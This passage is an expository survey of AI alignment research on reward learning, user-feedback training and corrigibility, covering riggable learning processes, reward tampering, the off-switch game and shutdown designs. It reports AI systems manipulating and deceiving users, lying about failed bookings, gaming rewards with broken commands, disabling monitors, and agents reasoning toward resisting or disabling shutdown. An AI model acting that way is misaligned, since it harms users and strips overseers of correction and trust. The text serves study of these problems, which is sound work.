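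Suppose the owner's liking for bare rooms would have stayed at 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, but under the robot's influence it falls by 0.02 a week. The gap between the actual value and 0.8 is 0.02 after one week, 0.04 after two and 0.20 after ten. The ten weekly gaps add up to 1.1, so if the limit on their total is 1, the robot breaks it in the tenth week.

Under this formula, a single lasting change uses up more of the budget every week, even if the robot never influences her again, so any permanent change eventually breaks the limit. Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit the speed of change, but it limits the distance from the baseline, so the robot could make nearly all of the allowed change in one week. And because the formula compares averages, a robot equally likely to push her up to 1.0 or down to 0.6 would count as having no influence.

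The result also depends on the baseline used for comparison. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right baseline for a teaching system might be a human tutor, since learning much would probably change what a pupil wants. They accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where addiction or discrimination has shaped what someone wants.

Kanwal and Tran add four other constraints. The agent should not set a person's short-term wants against her longer-term commitments and values. She should endorse the outcome when she looks back on it. The agent should not make her factual beliefs less accurate, and it should keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants. If the conspiracy theories are false, the rule about factual beliefs would probably protect Bob without anyone having to decide which Bob counts. It wouldn't help Derek, who was under no illusion that poetry would make him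 happy. The endorsement rule relies on the judgement of the person at the end, whom the agent has most reason to win over, so the budget is still needed to restrain the agent. Kanwal and Tran leave the budget, the distance measure and the baseline open, and acknowledge that setting them involves moral as well as empirical judgements.

### When a whole society's norms move

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind ask what happens if everyone has an assistant that has learned its user's past values. Their simulations usually contain 1,000 people. Each person has values V, and her assistant has an estimate of them, M. E represents the values that work best under present social conditions. At every step, her values move slightly towards E as she learns from experience, towards the average of her neighbours' values, and towards M because her assistant keeps reflecting M back to her. The assistant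 also updates M towards V. The researchers call the strength of the assistant's pull, α, "alignment strength", though they note that it is really a kind of influence.

If E moves at a steady speed v, and we leave out the neighbours and random variation, the user ends up trailing E by a distance of

v(α + λ)/(λw)

where λ is how fast the assistant updates its picture and w is how fast she learns. The assistant trails her by a further v/λ. With their default settings of v = 0.002, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05, the formulas give:

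| Assistant's pull α | User's distance behind E | Assistant's distance behind E | Gap between user and assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.02 |

The last column shows that people use the assistant about 99.8% of the time in all three cases, because in the model they decide whether to use it by how well it matches their own values. They use it this much even when it has left them six times as far behind. Tomašev and colleagues call this a *trust trap*, and show that a flattering assistant makes it harder to escape. An assistant that updates faster does less harm. Raising λ to 0.5 brings the distance in the last row back down to 0.08.

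They also simulated a sudden, extreme change in E. People with a weak assistant (α = 0.1) recovered quickly, while people with a strong one (α = 0.5), described as trapped, stayed far behind and kept using it. However, the simplified equations imply that this second group would eventually recover, but slowly. At the default settings, the lasting part of the gap takes about 128 steps to shrink by 63%, compared with 46 steps with the weak assistant.

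The effect grows if E itself depends on what people value, because institutions follow public opinion. Social change then slows to

v / (1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ))

where κ is how quickly institutions respond to the population's values. If κ equals w, society moves at half its original speed when the assistants exert no pull, a third when α is 0.1 and a seventh when α is 0.5.

Another finding, called *normative mode collapse*, has less to do with assistants. If two groups are best served by values of +1 and −1, strong enough social ties draw everyone to 0, which suits neither group. This result assumes that conditions have settled, by which time each assistant has caught up with its user and no longer pulls on her values. But a developer who gave every assistant the same fixed values would add a pull towards the centre even where social ties were weak.

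Tomašev and colleagues propose an assistant that weakens its influence on its user when she falls behind E, and updates its model of her faster. In their simulations, this lets people adapt after a shock. A real assistant could not measure E directly and would have to estimate it from other signals. The proposal also assumes that people should move towards E, which makes E the privileged evaluator for a whole society. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that some social changes are harmful, such as the erosion of human rights, and that assistants anchored to older values might then protect people. Under their proposal, however, an assistant would weaken its influence just when its user was resisting such a change.

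## Whether learning an objective while pursuing it tempts the agent to steer the learning

The household robot can choose when to ask its owner about the jigsaw. In the morning she would tell it to leave the jigsaw alone, but at midnight, half asleep, she would say "fine" to anything. If the robot treats her answer as evidence of what she wants, it gains nothing by waiting, because it knows a sleepy "fine" carries almost no information. If her answer instead *sets* the robot's reward, and clearing things away is an easy way to earn reward, the robot does best by waiting until midnight to ask.

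Supporters of inference expect a person's answer to serve as evidence of her reward. In an assistance game, that reward exists before the robot acts, so the robot can only discover it. Critics reply that in many practical systems the answer sets the reward. A procedure turns people's responses into a reward function, and the agent is then rewarded according to that function, so it can earn more by steering the procedure towards a function that is easy to score well on.

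### A child choosing a career

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) formalize the critics' worry in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. They define a learning process as a rule that assigns a probability to each candidate reward function based on everything the agent has done and observed. The agent knows the rule and tries to score well on whichever reward function it learns.

The process is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the environment determine the reward and the agent's actions affect only how much it learns about those facts. In symbols, each possible environment μ has its own probabilities for the reward functions, and the process averages them over the agent's beliefs about which environment it is in:

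P(R | history) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | history)

A weaker property concerns only the average of the reward functions the learning process might end with, weighted by their probabilities. The process is *unriggable* if this average is the same whatever policy the agent follows, and *riggable* otherwise.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate these definitions with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and takes the answer as final. The banking reward is easier to satisfy and is worth 10, while the medicine reward is worth 1. The rule for learning from the answer stays the same, but which of the defined properties it has depends on what the parents would say.

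| What the child believes about the parents | Expected score if it asks the mother | Expected score if it asks the father | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to give either answer, independently | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 10 | 1 | Riggable |

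A child who knows which career each parent would name, and that the two differ, chooses its own career by choosing which parent to ask. If the parents agree, the answer is already fixed and the child can learn it from either one.

The middle row is less obvious. The parent's answer there can't just be evidence of some fact about the family that determines the right career. In a family where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child who asks the mother first becomes certain of banking without knowing what the father would have said. A child who asks the father first becomes equally certain of medicine. If the answers were only evidence of a fact, that fact would have to make both careers right, which is impossible.

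A chess example shows how an agent can gain by influencing the learning process without changing the probability of each reward. A coin toss decides which side the agent plays. As white, it gets a reward of 1 if white wins, and as black, it gets 1 if white doesn't win. Before the toss, the agent may swap the two rewards without swapping the sides. Each reward still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap, the agent gets its reward by losing, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning. If the agent can win half its games when it tries to win and lose 99% of them on purpose, swapping raises its expected reward from 0.5 to 0.99.

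Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, and Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one that predicts the same observations and gives the same average reward function after every complete history, provided the set of possible environments is rich enough. The two processes therefore lead to the same best behaviour. For the child with independent parents, with B for the banker reward and D for the doctor reward, the construction gives:

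- 1.5B − 0.5D if both parents would say "banker";
- 1.5D − 0.5B if both would say "doctor";
- 0.5B + 0.5D if they would disagree.

When a child hears "banker" from its mother, its parents are equally likely to agree or disagree on banking, and the average of the two rewards is exactly B, as it should be. But few people would think that a second parent's agreement makes banking one and a half times as worthwhile. By the same theorem, the chess process has an uninfluenceable equivalent, and an agent that followed that equivalent would still lose on purpose. So uninfluenceability protects people only if they care about the facts that determine the reward.

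### A certain loss, and a remedy

A riggable learning process can lead an agent to act against every objective it might end up with. Suppose the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and that asking the mother now lowers both rewards by 1. The child still asks her, because it then gets 10 − 1 = 9 under the banker reward, whereas asking the father would get it 1 under the doctor reward. Yet asking the father scores higher under either reward, with 10 rather than 9 for the banker reward and 1 rather than 0 for the doctor reward. The child accepts the lower score because asking the mother means it will be judged by the more generous reward.

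Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never accepts a guaranteed loss of this kind. For every riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions makes the best policy accept one. Swapping which career each answer stands for is an example of a relabelling. An agent with a riggable process doesn't necessarily take such losses, but changing what the answers mean could be enough to make it do so.

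Their remedy, which works for any learning process, is for the designer to pick a default policy and have the agent pursue the reward that the process would have produced under that policy. Suppose an agent is told to maximise a reward written in an envelope. If someone wrote the reward an hour ago, the learning process is uninfluenceable. If the reward is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write it itself. But if the reward is what someone would have written had the agent stayed switched off, the agent gains nothing by writing its own note, because that note is no evidence of what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

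Armstrong and colleagues tested the remedy on a 4 × 3 grid. The money and a stethoscope were each one step from the start, in opposite directions. The father stood one step away and the mother two, and every step reduced the reward by 0.1. An ordinary agent that had asked nobody gave the two careers equal weight. The counterfactual agent pursued the career the mother would name if it went straight to her, and the researchers scored both agents by that answer.

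| The parents' answers | What the ordinary agent does | Its score by its own learned reward | Its score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent, either equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
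| Always agree, either equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the ordinary agent already knows what the mother will say, but its reward changes only when it hears her say it, so it makes a pointless trip. In the second, it knows that any answer would commit it to medicine, so it avoids asking. In the third, it asks the father because he is closer, and ends up in the wrong career when the parents disagree.

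The counterfactual agent performs best partly by definition, because its default policy is also the standard of correctness. Someone had to decide that the mother's answer was the correct one. The designer must also specify what counts as a parent and as asking, which Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge could be a hard problem in itself.

### Judging plans by the present reward

An agent may also be able to alter its reward function directly. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's initial reward is +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. If the agent passes the user, she corrects the reward. The agent can also step on two tiles that flip the signs of these rewards. An ordinary reinforcement learner sets both rewards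 to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds.

The first remedy Everitt and colleagues discuss is to judge every plan by the reward function the agent has *now*. If Rₖ is the reward function at step k, an agent choosing its action at that step maximises

Σₜ Rₖ(sₜ)

over the future states sₜ, whatever the reward function may be by then. Flipping a sign no longer makes a plan look better, because the new function has no part in judging it.

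The agent's incentives depend on what it assumes about its own later behaviour. If it foresees that it will pursue diamonds after being corrected, it has a reason to prevent the correction, since diamonds are worthless by its present reward. Everitt and colleagues show that such an agent avoids the user and gathers rocks. An agent that plans as though it will always follow its present reward has no reason to avoid the user or touch the tiles. In their example, it passes her, accepts the correction and gathers diamonds.

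Which version is better depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward from accidents or to let the user change it. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning, which estimates the value of acting optimally from now on, may naturally ignore future changes to the reward. They add that some variants of SARSA, which estimates the value of what the agent will actually do, may naturally take them into account.

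An agent that ignores future changes to its objective doesn't resist correction, but it also has no reason to seek correction or prepare for it. This is a disadvantage when the objective ought to change. Such a household robot might give away the bookshelf in March, even if it could predict that the owner would want it in June. In the rocks example, the agent could spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area and then have to push them out again.

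Agents with an uninfluenceable learning process can plan for such changes, which is the strongest argument for inference. Everitt and colleagues analyse agents that learn the intended reward directly, as in an assistance game. The only reason such an agent can have to affect the user's feedback is to make it more informative, provided that the feedback has no direct effect on the world, that it reveals nothing about how the world works, and that the reward doesn't depend on it.

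Even then, the agent might forcibly interrogate the user to learn faster. Like any agent that infers people's wishes from their behaviour, it also needs a correct model of how their behaviour relates to their wishes. Assuming that people choose more or less rationally does not account for feedback that the agent itself has corrupted. If the model is wrong, the agent may also dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

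The counterfactual remedy avoids specifying that account, but it can also miss real changes in what the owner wants. Suppose she now finds bare rooms bleak, but only because the robot kept them bare. If its default policy was to do nothing, the robot concludes that she would still have liked tidy rooms, and it keeps clearing her books away. The remedy stops the robot from influencing what it learns, but not from changing what she wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* uses "uninfluenceable" differently, to describe a person whose wants would develop the same way whatever the agent did.

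Everitt and colleagues propose an agent that learns by an uninfluenceable process and plans for what it might learn, but ignores the possibility that someone will replace the process itself. If the learning goes wrong, the user can replace the process with a fixed reward, and the agent has no reason to stop her.

### What happened when companies trained on their users' reactions

Language models provide a practical test, because developers increasingly train them on their users' reactions. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment with simulated users. They repeatedly collected conversations with a model, rated some with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and retrained the model on those ratings.

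They did this in four settings. Users described harmful urges to a chatbot therapist, asked for advice about a risky action, asked political questions, or tried to book tickets without knowing that the booking tool had failed. The model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already received safety training and behaved well in most settings at first. Within a few rounds, it encouraged drug use and theft, agreed with extreme political opinions, and told users that failed bookings had succeeded.

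In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of users likely to reward harmful answers. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and treated everyone else properly. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxicity.

Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm, even though it could improve the model's test scores. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the model replaced lying with a tactic that was harder to detect, asking users whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

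Larger Gemma-2 models behaved similarly. The weak point of this evidence is that Williams and colleagues simulated the users with language models. They accept that some of the simulated feedback was unrealistic for most people, but argue that a vulnerable minority of users would be enough to produce the behavior.

Evidence from real users came in 2025, when OpenAI reported that its April update to GPT-4o had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have helped make the model sycophantic. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy as a tendency to endorse a user's false belief when the prompt reveals it. OpenAI said it believed the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal (quoted in Willison, 2025). In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Because several things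 changed at once, the episode can't show how much the ratings contributed.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a controlled comparison from Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which chatbot messages would receive a heart from the user (about one in a thousand did). They used that prediction as part of the chatbot's reward. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, giving the prediction a small weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and tripling the weight raised it by 28%. Helpfulness scores fell further as the weight rose, and safety scores fell in both versions.

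The heavily trained chatbot also began closing with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!". Han and colleagues had noticed that people often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so a chatbot that says goodbye can collect more hearts without being more useful, much as a robot can get more permissions by asking at midnight.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, retrains its coding model on users' responses as often as every five hours. Cursor at first discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid command. The model learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, so those failures never counted against it. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. People who want agents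 to infer their objectives hope that an uncertain agent will ask questions, but this model's questions had become a way to avoid the evidence that users' responses to its edits would have provided.

Cursor fixed both problems by changing the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks easier to catch, since people trying to finish their work notice them and each trick then serves as a bug report. They add that a higher score means a better model if the reward captures what users want, but whether it does is the point in dispute. Their account also comes from the company that makes the product, and it covers only the tricks that somebody caught.

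Some reward hacking will be harder to detect. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, larger models are more sycophantic because they are better at inferring what a user believes. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes a reward model that predicts several user behaviours over different periods instead of one reaction, so that developers can see which behaviour a model is exploiting and penalise the model for it.

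None of these models needed to plan a change to its own reward. Training reinforces whatever has earned good reactions, including answers that affected when people reacted or what they knew at the time. The experiments therefore support the critics' claim that an agent that can influence its feedback will be rewarded for doing so. They don't test the stranger predictions about agents that understand their own learning process, such as that they would accept a guaranteed loss to get an easier objective.

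### Staying open to revision

Armstrong and colleagues wrote that if humans can modify a learning process while it runs, "it will almost certainly be riggable". The owner revises the robot's reward in response to what she sees, and what she sees depends on what the robot does. Under their definition, even a slight dependence on the robot's actions makes the process riggable, so they suggested looking for processes that are "almost unriggable" and easier to modify.

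*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) is the most developed recent attempt to separate accepting a revision from benefiting from it. Its example is an agent heading for a target across a tile that sometimes triggers a request to shut down. On the way, the agent can press a button that disables these requests. If the designer forbids it to refuse requests, it has a reason to press the button. Rewarding it for accepting them instead gives it a reason to loop back and trigger more.

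Hudson instead lets the agent refuse updates without penalty, then scores each action by the value it would have under the original goal *if the agent refused*, plus a small bonus δ for accepting. Suppose the tile requests a shutdown half the time, reaching the target is worth 10, pressing the button carries a penalty of 1, and δ is 0.1.

| | Original goal, refusing | Original goal, accepting | New goal, refusing | New goal, accepting |
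|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the target | 10 | 5 | 10 | 10.1 |
| Press the button first | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9.1 |

Under the new goal, the best choice is to go straight to the target and accept any request. The agent looks only at the score for its next action, so it can't gain by protecting the goal for later. Hudson proves that this works for nearly any goal that doesn't include its own preservation, with no loss of performance before the first update request, as long as an action's outcomes don't depend on which goal the agent has.

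In a small test, an agent picked fruit under a reward that a supervisor could update. When the designer gave a large reward for updates, the agent often ignored ripe fruit beside it to go after fruit that would trigger an update. The transformed goal mostly avoided this, and a version written into language models' prompts cut how often they disabled a monitor from 73% to 1%. But the transformed goal still doesn't penalize an action that blocks updates without losing the agent any reward.

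The agent's score assumes that no update takes effect, so the agent gains nothing by steering the owner towards an easier objective. For the same reason, it doesn't prepare for her to change her mind, so the bookshelf is still at risk. A designer could apply the transformation to a goal that already includes learning from the owner, but the agent might then rig that learning.

To answer the doubt raised in 2020, someone would need to build an agent that seeks its owner's opinion, adopts revisions its designer never planned for, and ends up with nearly the same objective on average however it behaves. Researchers could measure the last property by having similar groups of people revise the rewards of two agents, one trained to score highly and one following a fixed policy. If the first agent regularly ended up with easier objectives, the gap would show how riggable the process was. Han and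 colleagues' live test was large enough for this comparison, but it counted hearts and gave users no way to revise the reward.

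## Whether uncertainty about the objective keeps an agent open to correction

A robot with a fixed reward for tidying is about to sweep up a jigsaw when its owner reaches for the off switch. Even without a survival instinct, the robot has a reason to stop her, because it can't tidy once it is off. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Russell and his colleagues argue that a robot unsure of its objective has a reason to *defer* to a person, meaning to let her stop or correct it, because she knows something about the objective that it doesn't. Critics such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answer that this reason fades as the robot learns. It can also be missing from the start if the robot has the wrong model of what she might want.

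### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a single decision by a robot, which can take an action, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait while a person decides whether to switch it off. The action is worth U to the person, and switching off is worth 0. She knows U, but the robot knows only how likely each value of U is. Its goal is to do what is best for her.

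If the robot decides alone, the best it can expect is max(E[U], 0), where E[U] is the average of U over its beliefs. If it waits, a rational person lets it go ahead only when U is positive, so it expects E[max(U, 0)]. E[max(U, 0)] is never lower than max(E[U], 0), because max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 9 − 2 = 7 on average. Deferring to a perfect judge is worth 9, because she stops the robot whenever the action would do harm. This advantage requires her decision to depend on U. If lightning were equally likely to switch the robot off whether the action was good or bad, waiting to see if it struck would be worth only a fraction of 7.

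People also make mistakes. If the person judging the action is right with probability q, deferring is worth 0.9 × 10q − 0.1 × 20(1 − q), or 11q − 2. Acting without deferring is worth 7, so the robot stops deferring once q falls below 9/11, about 0.82. Sometimes it should stop deferring, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch.

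They also consider a person who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here π(U) is the probability that she allows an action worth U, and π′(U) is how quickly that probability rises with U. A correction is any decision that overrides the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her decisions follow the action's value. The second term is what the robot would lose if corrections happened at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

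A designer might try to give the robot a stronger reason to wait by making it more uncertain than the evidence warrants. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this made the robot more willing to wait but less useful. Its usefulness fell more steeply when it had more actions to choose from.

### What happens as the agent learns

The robot's reason to defer shrinks as it becomes more confident that the action is good:

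| Probability that the action is bad | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | How often the judge must be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 9 | 82% |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 98% |
| 0.1% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 99.8% |

Few people are right 99.8% of the time. The game also assumes that waiting does not reduce utility. If waiting reduced it by 0.5, the robot in the second row would act without consulting even a perfect judge.

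Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in an online AI alignment reference, argues that an agent may resist shutdown even when it is very uncertain about its objective. In the entry's example, an AI considers three candidate objectives and is pursuing the first when it sees its programmers heading for the off switch. It concludes that the first is wrong and the other two are equally likely. A compromise between those two would score 4 under either. If the AI shuts down, the programmers will pursue the right one and score 7, so shutting down beats compromising. But the AI could also disable the switch, study the programmers until it knows which objective is right, and pursue that one for a score of 10.

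Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the robot in their off-switch game can learn about the objective only from the person's decision about the switch. If it had other sources of information, it might have a reason to disable the switch, learn what it needs elsewhere and then decide.

A designer can't keep an AI open to correction by making its uncertainty about the objective impossible to resolve. If the AI can't learn about its objective from anything people do, it can't learn from their pressing the off switch either, and it would act on the average of its candidate objectives.

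This matters less if the AI learns the right objective, since people would then want it to keep running. The Arbital entry grants that a starting belief that reliably led to the true objective would solve much of the alignment problem, but warns that nobody knows how to write one, and that an AI heading for the wrong answer would also resist attempts to change how it learns. The Astral Codex Ten post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the point with an AI that plans to cover the universe in paperclips of humans' favourite colour and is uncertain only about the colour.

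### When the agent's model is wrong

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructs cases where an agent is uncertain about the objective and still can't be corrected. In one example, the agent can take an action worth 2 − 52θ or a safe alternative worth 1. θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and only the person knows which. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has reversed a sign, so that the agent believes the first action is worth 2 + 52θ.

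The faulty agent doesn't know θ either, but its uncertainty doesn't affect its choice. It expects the first action to earn either 2 or 54, both more than the 1 from the safe action, so it ignores any order to take the safe one. In 5% of cases, the sign is wrong and θ is 1, and the person loses 50. These cases lower her average by 2.5, which is more than she can gain from the other cases because no outcome is worth more than 2.

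Giving the designer an off switch doesn't help if the agent decides whether to obey it, because the faulty agent ignores the order to shut down for the same reason. If the designer instead hard-codes obedience to the switch, she can order the safe action and shut the agent down if it disobeys. She then gets 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9.

An agent that knows about a hard-coded shutdown switch may take a route where the switch doesn't work. Carey considers rewarding the agent for accepting shutdown. If the reward is large, even a correctly programmed agent shuts itself down and does nothing useful. If the reward equals what the agent expects from carrying on, it has no reason to resist, but any small benefit from avoiding the switch, such as finding a use for the switch's parts, gives it one.

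The theorems about deference assume that the agent has the right reward function and starting beliefs, but people need an off switch most when something in the agent is wrong. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module whose code engineers can verify separately. The rest of the agent should have no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it.

A less dramatic error is to leave out something the person cares about. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order in each round, infers the person's preferences from her orders so far, and decides for itself what to do. The paper proves that with a correct model, the best such robot never does worse on average than one that obeys every order, and does better unless she always gives the best order. If she gives the best order 80% of the time, the robot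 eventually obeys about 80% of her orders, so some disobedience results from successful learning.

A robot with an incomplete model of preferences can do worse by disobeying. For example, a household robot that knows only about tidiness and speed would take an order to leave the sofa alone at midnight for a mistake. In simulations with ten actions described by ten features, robots that lacked some of the features obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they would have with the correct model, but in the long run they gained just as much from their independence as robots with the correct model. Hadfield-Menell shows that a robot with an incomplete model can keep taking inferior actions indefinitely.

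Milli and colleagues suggest a way for a robot to detect that its model of the reward lacks a feature. The robot picks the reward that makes the person's orders most likely. After a single order, it obeys if at least one reward it can represent would make that order best. The robot can therefore obey, say, the first ten orders, and check for each one whether it would have chosen the same action had that been the only order it received. If it often wouldn't have, it probably lacks a feature and should keep obeying. In simulations, this check improved the results of robots with missing features and did not harm the others.

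The check can miss other errors. Carey describes an agent that can't tell a good action from a bad one and always performs the bad one. Because the two look the same to the agent, it sees the person choose the same action every time, predicts her choices perfectly and passes the check. If the good action is shutting down, the agent may permanently ignore shutdown orders.

Even a person who acts perfectly may be unable to correct a robot's wrong belief quickly. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* analyses actions that are best under both the true goal and a false one. Suppose the true goal has one best action, and the false goal has two, that action and another, which are equally likely to be chosen. Seeing the shared action only doubles the odds in favour of the true goal, so a robot that gave the true goal a probability of 5% would raise it to a little under 10%.

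The off-switch result parallels a theorem that free information never has a negative expected value. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, objects that an AI agent might not value learning, and that even an agent that does might not be certain of learning people's actual preferences.

### When the person and the agent see different things

In the original game, the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its main example, an AI helps a person delete files. She knows which of two operating system versions her computer runs, and the AI knows which version the deletion code is compatible with. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

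| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old operating system | +3 | −5 |
| New operating system | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the human can't tell which code it has. Her best policy is to stop it on the old system and let it proceed on the new one, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the AI instead runs old code at once and waits only when it has new code, she can infer which code it has from whether it waits, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So even though the AI shares her objective and she is perfectly rational, under the best plan it acts without asking half the time.

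Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always defer without loss if the person knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything she knows. When each knows something the other doesn't, giving her more information can make the AI defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the AI always defers when she sees only the first digit of the version number. When she sees the full number, under the best plan it acts alone on one of the two types of code, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33.

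Communication can have the same effect. In some examples, adding one possible message changes the AI from always deferring to the person to almost never deferring. If the AI can tell the person everything it has observed, it can always defer, but a very capable system may observe far more than anyone has time to read. If the person doesn't infer anything from the AI's choice to defer, more information can make the pair worse off. An AI that controls what the person sees could therefore have a reason to show them less.

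In these games, acting alone benefits the person because the AI has the right payoffs. An outside observer would find it hard to tell this AI from a faulty one that bypassed her for bad reasons.

### Keeping the uncertainty from running out

Supporters of the uncertainty approach can reply that the agent should consider a much wider set of candidate objectives. Milli and colleagues' simulations support this, since extra features made the robot more obedient with little loss of performance. Considering a wider set is also more practical than in 2017, as Laidlaw and colleagues showed with their Minecraft assistant. But every goal that assistant considered was an arrangement of the same kinds of block, and the rule for scoring them was correct. The experiment didn't test a goal outside the set or an order to shut down.

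A wide set of candidate objectives helps most with omissions that a designer can partly foresee. It wouldn't help Carey's faulty agent, whose error lies in how it scores every candidate. Carey adds that an agent would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that exact reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. The agent therefore has to approximate, and any candidate the approximation leaves out still has the zero-prior problem: its probability starts at zero, and no evidence can raise it.

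The robot could also assume that what its owner wants is still changing. Suppose it has just established that an action is good, but each day there is a 1% chance that her view of the action flips. After 11 days without new information, the probability that the action is bad is back to about 10%, and deferring is again worth 2 more than acting. As long as the robot expects her views to keep changing, it can never finish learning what she wants.

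This gives the robot a lasting reason to stay informed, but that isn't quite a reason to accept shutdown, because it could disable the switch and keep watching its owner. The reply also depends on a good estimate of how often people change their minds. If the robot puts the daily chance of a flip at 0.01%, deferring after 11 days is worth only about 0.02 more than acting. A robot able to influence its owner could even reduce its uncertainty by discouraging her from changing her mind.

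### Making deference a separate requirement

Other researchers want the agent to accept correction whatever it believes about its objective. Hudson points out that the off-switch result applies only to an agent that is already trying to serve a person's interests, and building such an agent is itself a hard problem. The corrigibility transformation doesn't depend on solving that problem.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward, added up over time, can meet a standard list of five criteria for correctable agents across a broad class of decision problems. It instead proposes several rewards in a strict order of priority. The agent compares its options by the safety rewards first and uses the task reward only to break ties. No sign error in the task reward, however large, could then outweigh an order to stop. An error in the safety rewards could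 still lead the agent to disobey the order, but those rewards are shorter and easier to check than a description of everything a person wants.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes a different design, which *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes as needing no uncertainty about the objective. Thornley's agent has *incomplete preferences*: for some pairs of outcomes, such as a shorter run and a longer one, it neither prefers one nor counts them as exactly equal. This could solve the problem with Carey's payment scheme, where a tiny benefit was enough to make the agent avoid its switch, because a small bonus that would break an exact tie need not create a preference between outcomes like these. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for combining such preferences with uncertainty and with values that no amount of a lesser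 good can outweigh.

A separate requirement to obey orders must specify whose orders count, since the toddler in the car shouldn't have a veto. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) limits the requirement to specified circumstances. It also drops a common rule that an agent must never try to bring about its own shutdown, because perhaps an agent should do so if its actions would lead to catastrophe. Someone must still specify the circumstances, and the agent must recognise them correctly.

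Milli and colleagues' theorems show that strict obedience can make a robot less useful to its owner, but how much less depends on the order. An owner who stops her robot by mistake can usually switch it on again, so hard-coding obedience to the off switch does little harm. For everyday instructions, a robot that uses its judgement may serve her better, though Milli and colleagues recommend erring on the side of obedience for now. The case for a separate obedience requirement is strongest for shutdown, because uncertainty about the objective protects people least when the agent's model is wrong. Neither uncertainty nor required obedience helps if the owner can't see that anything needs stopping.

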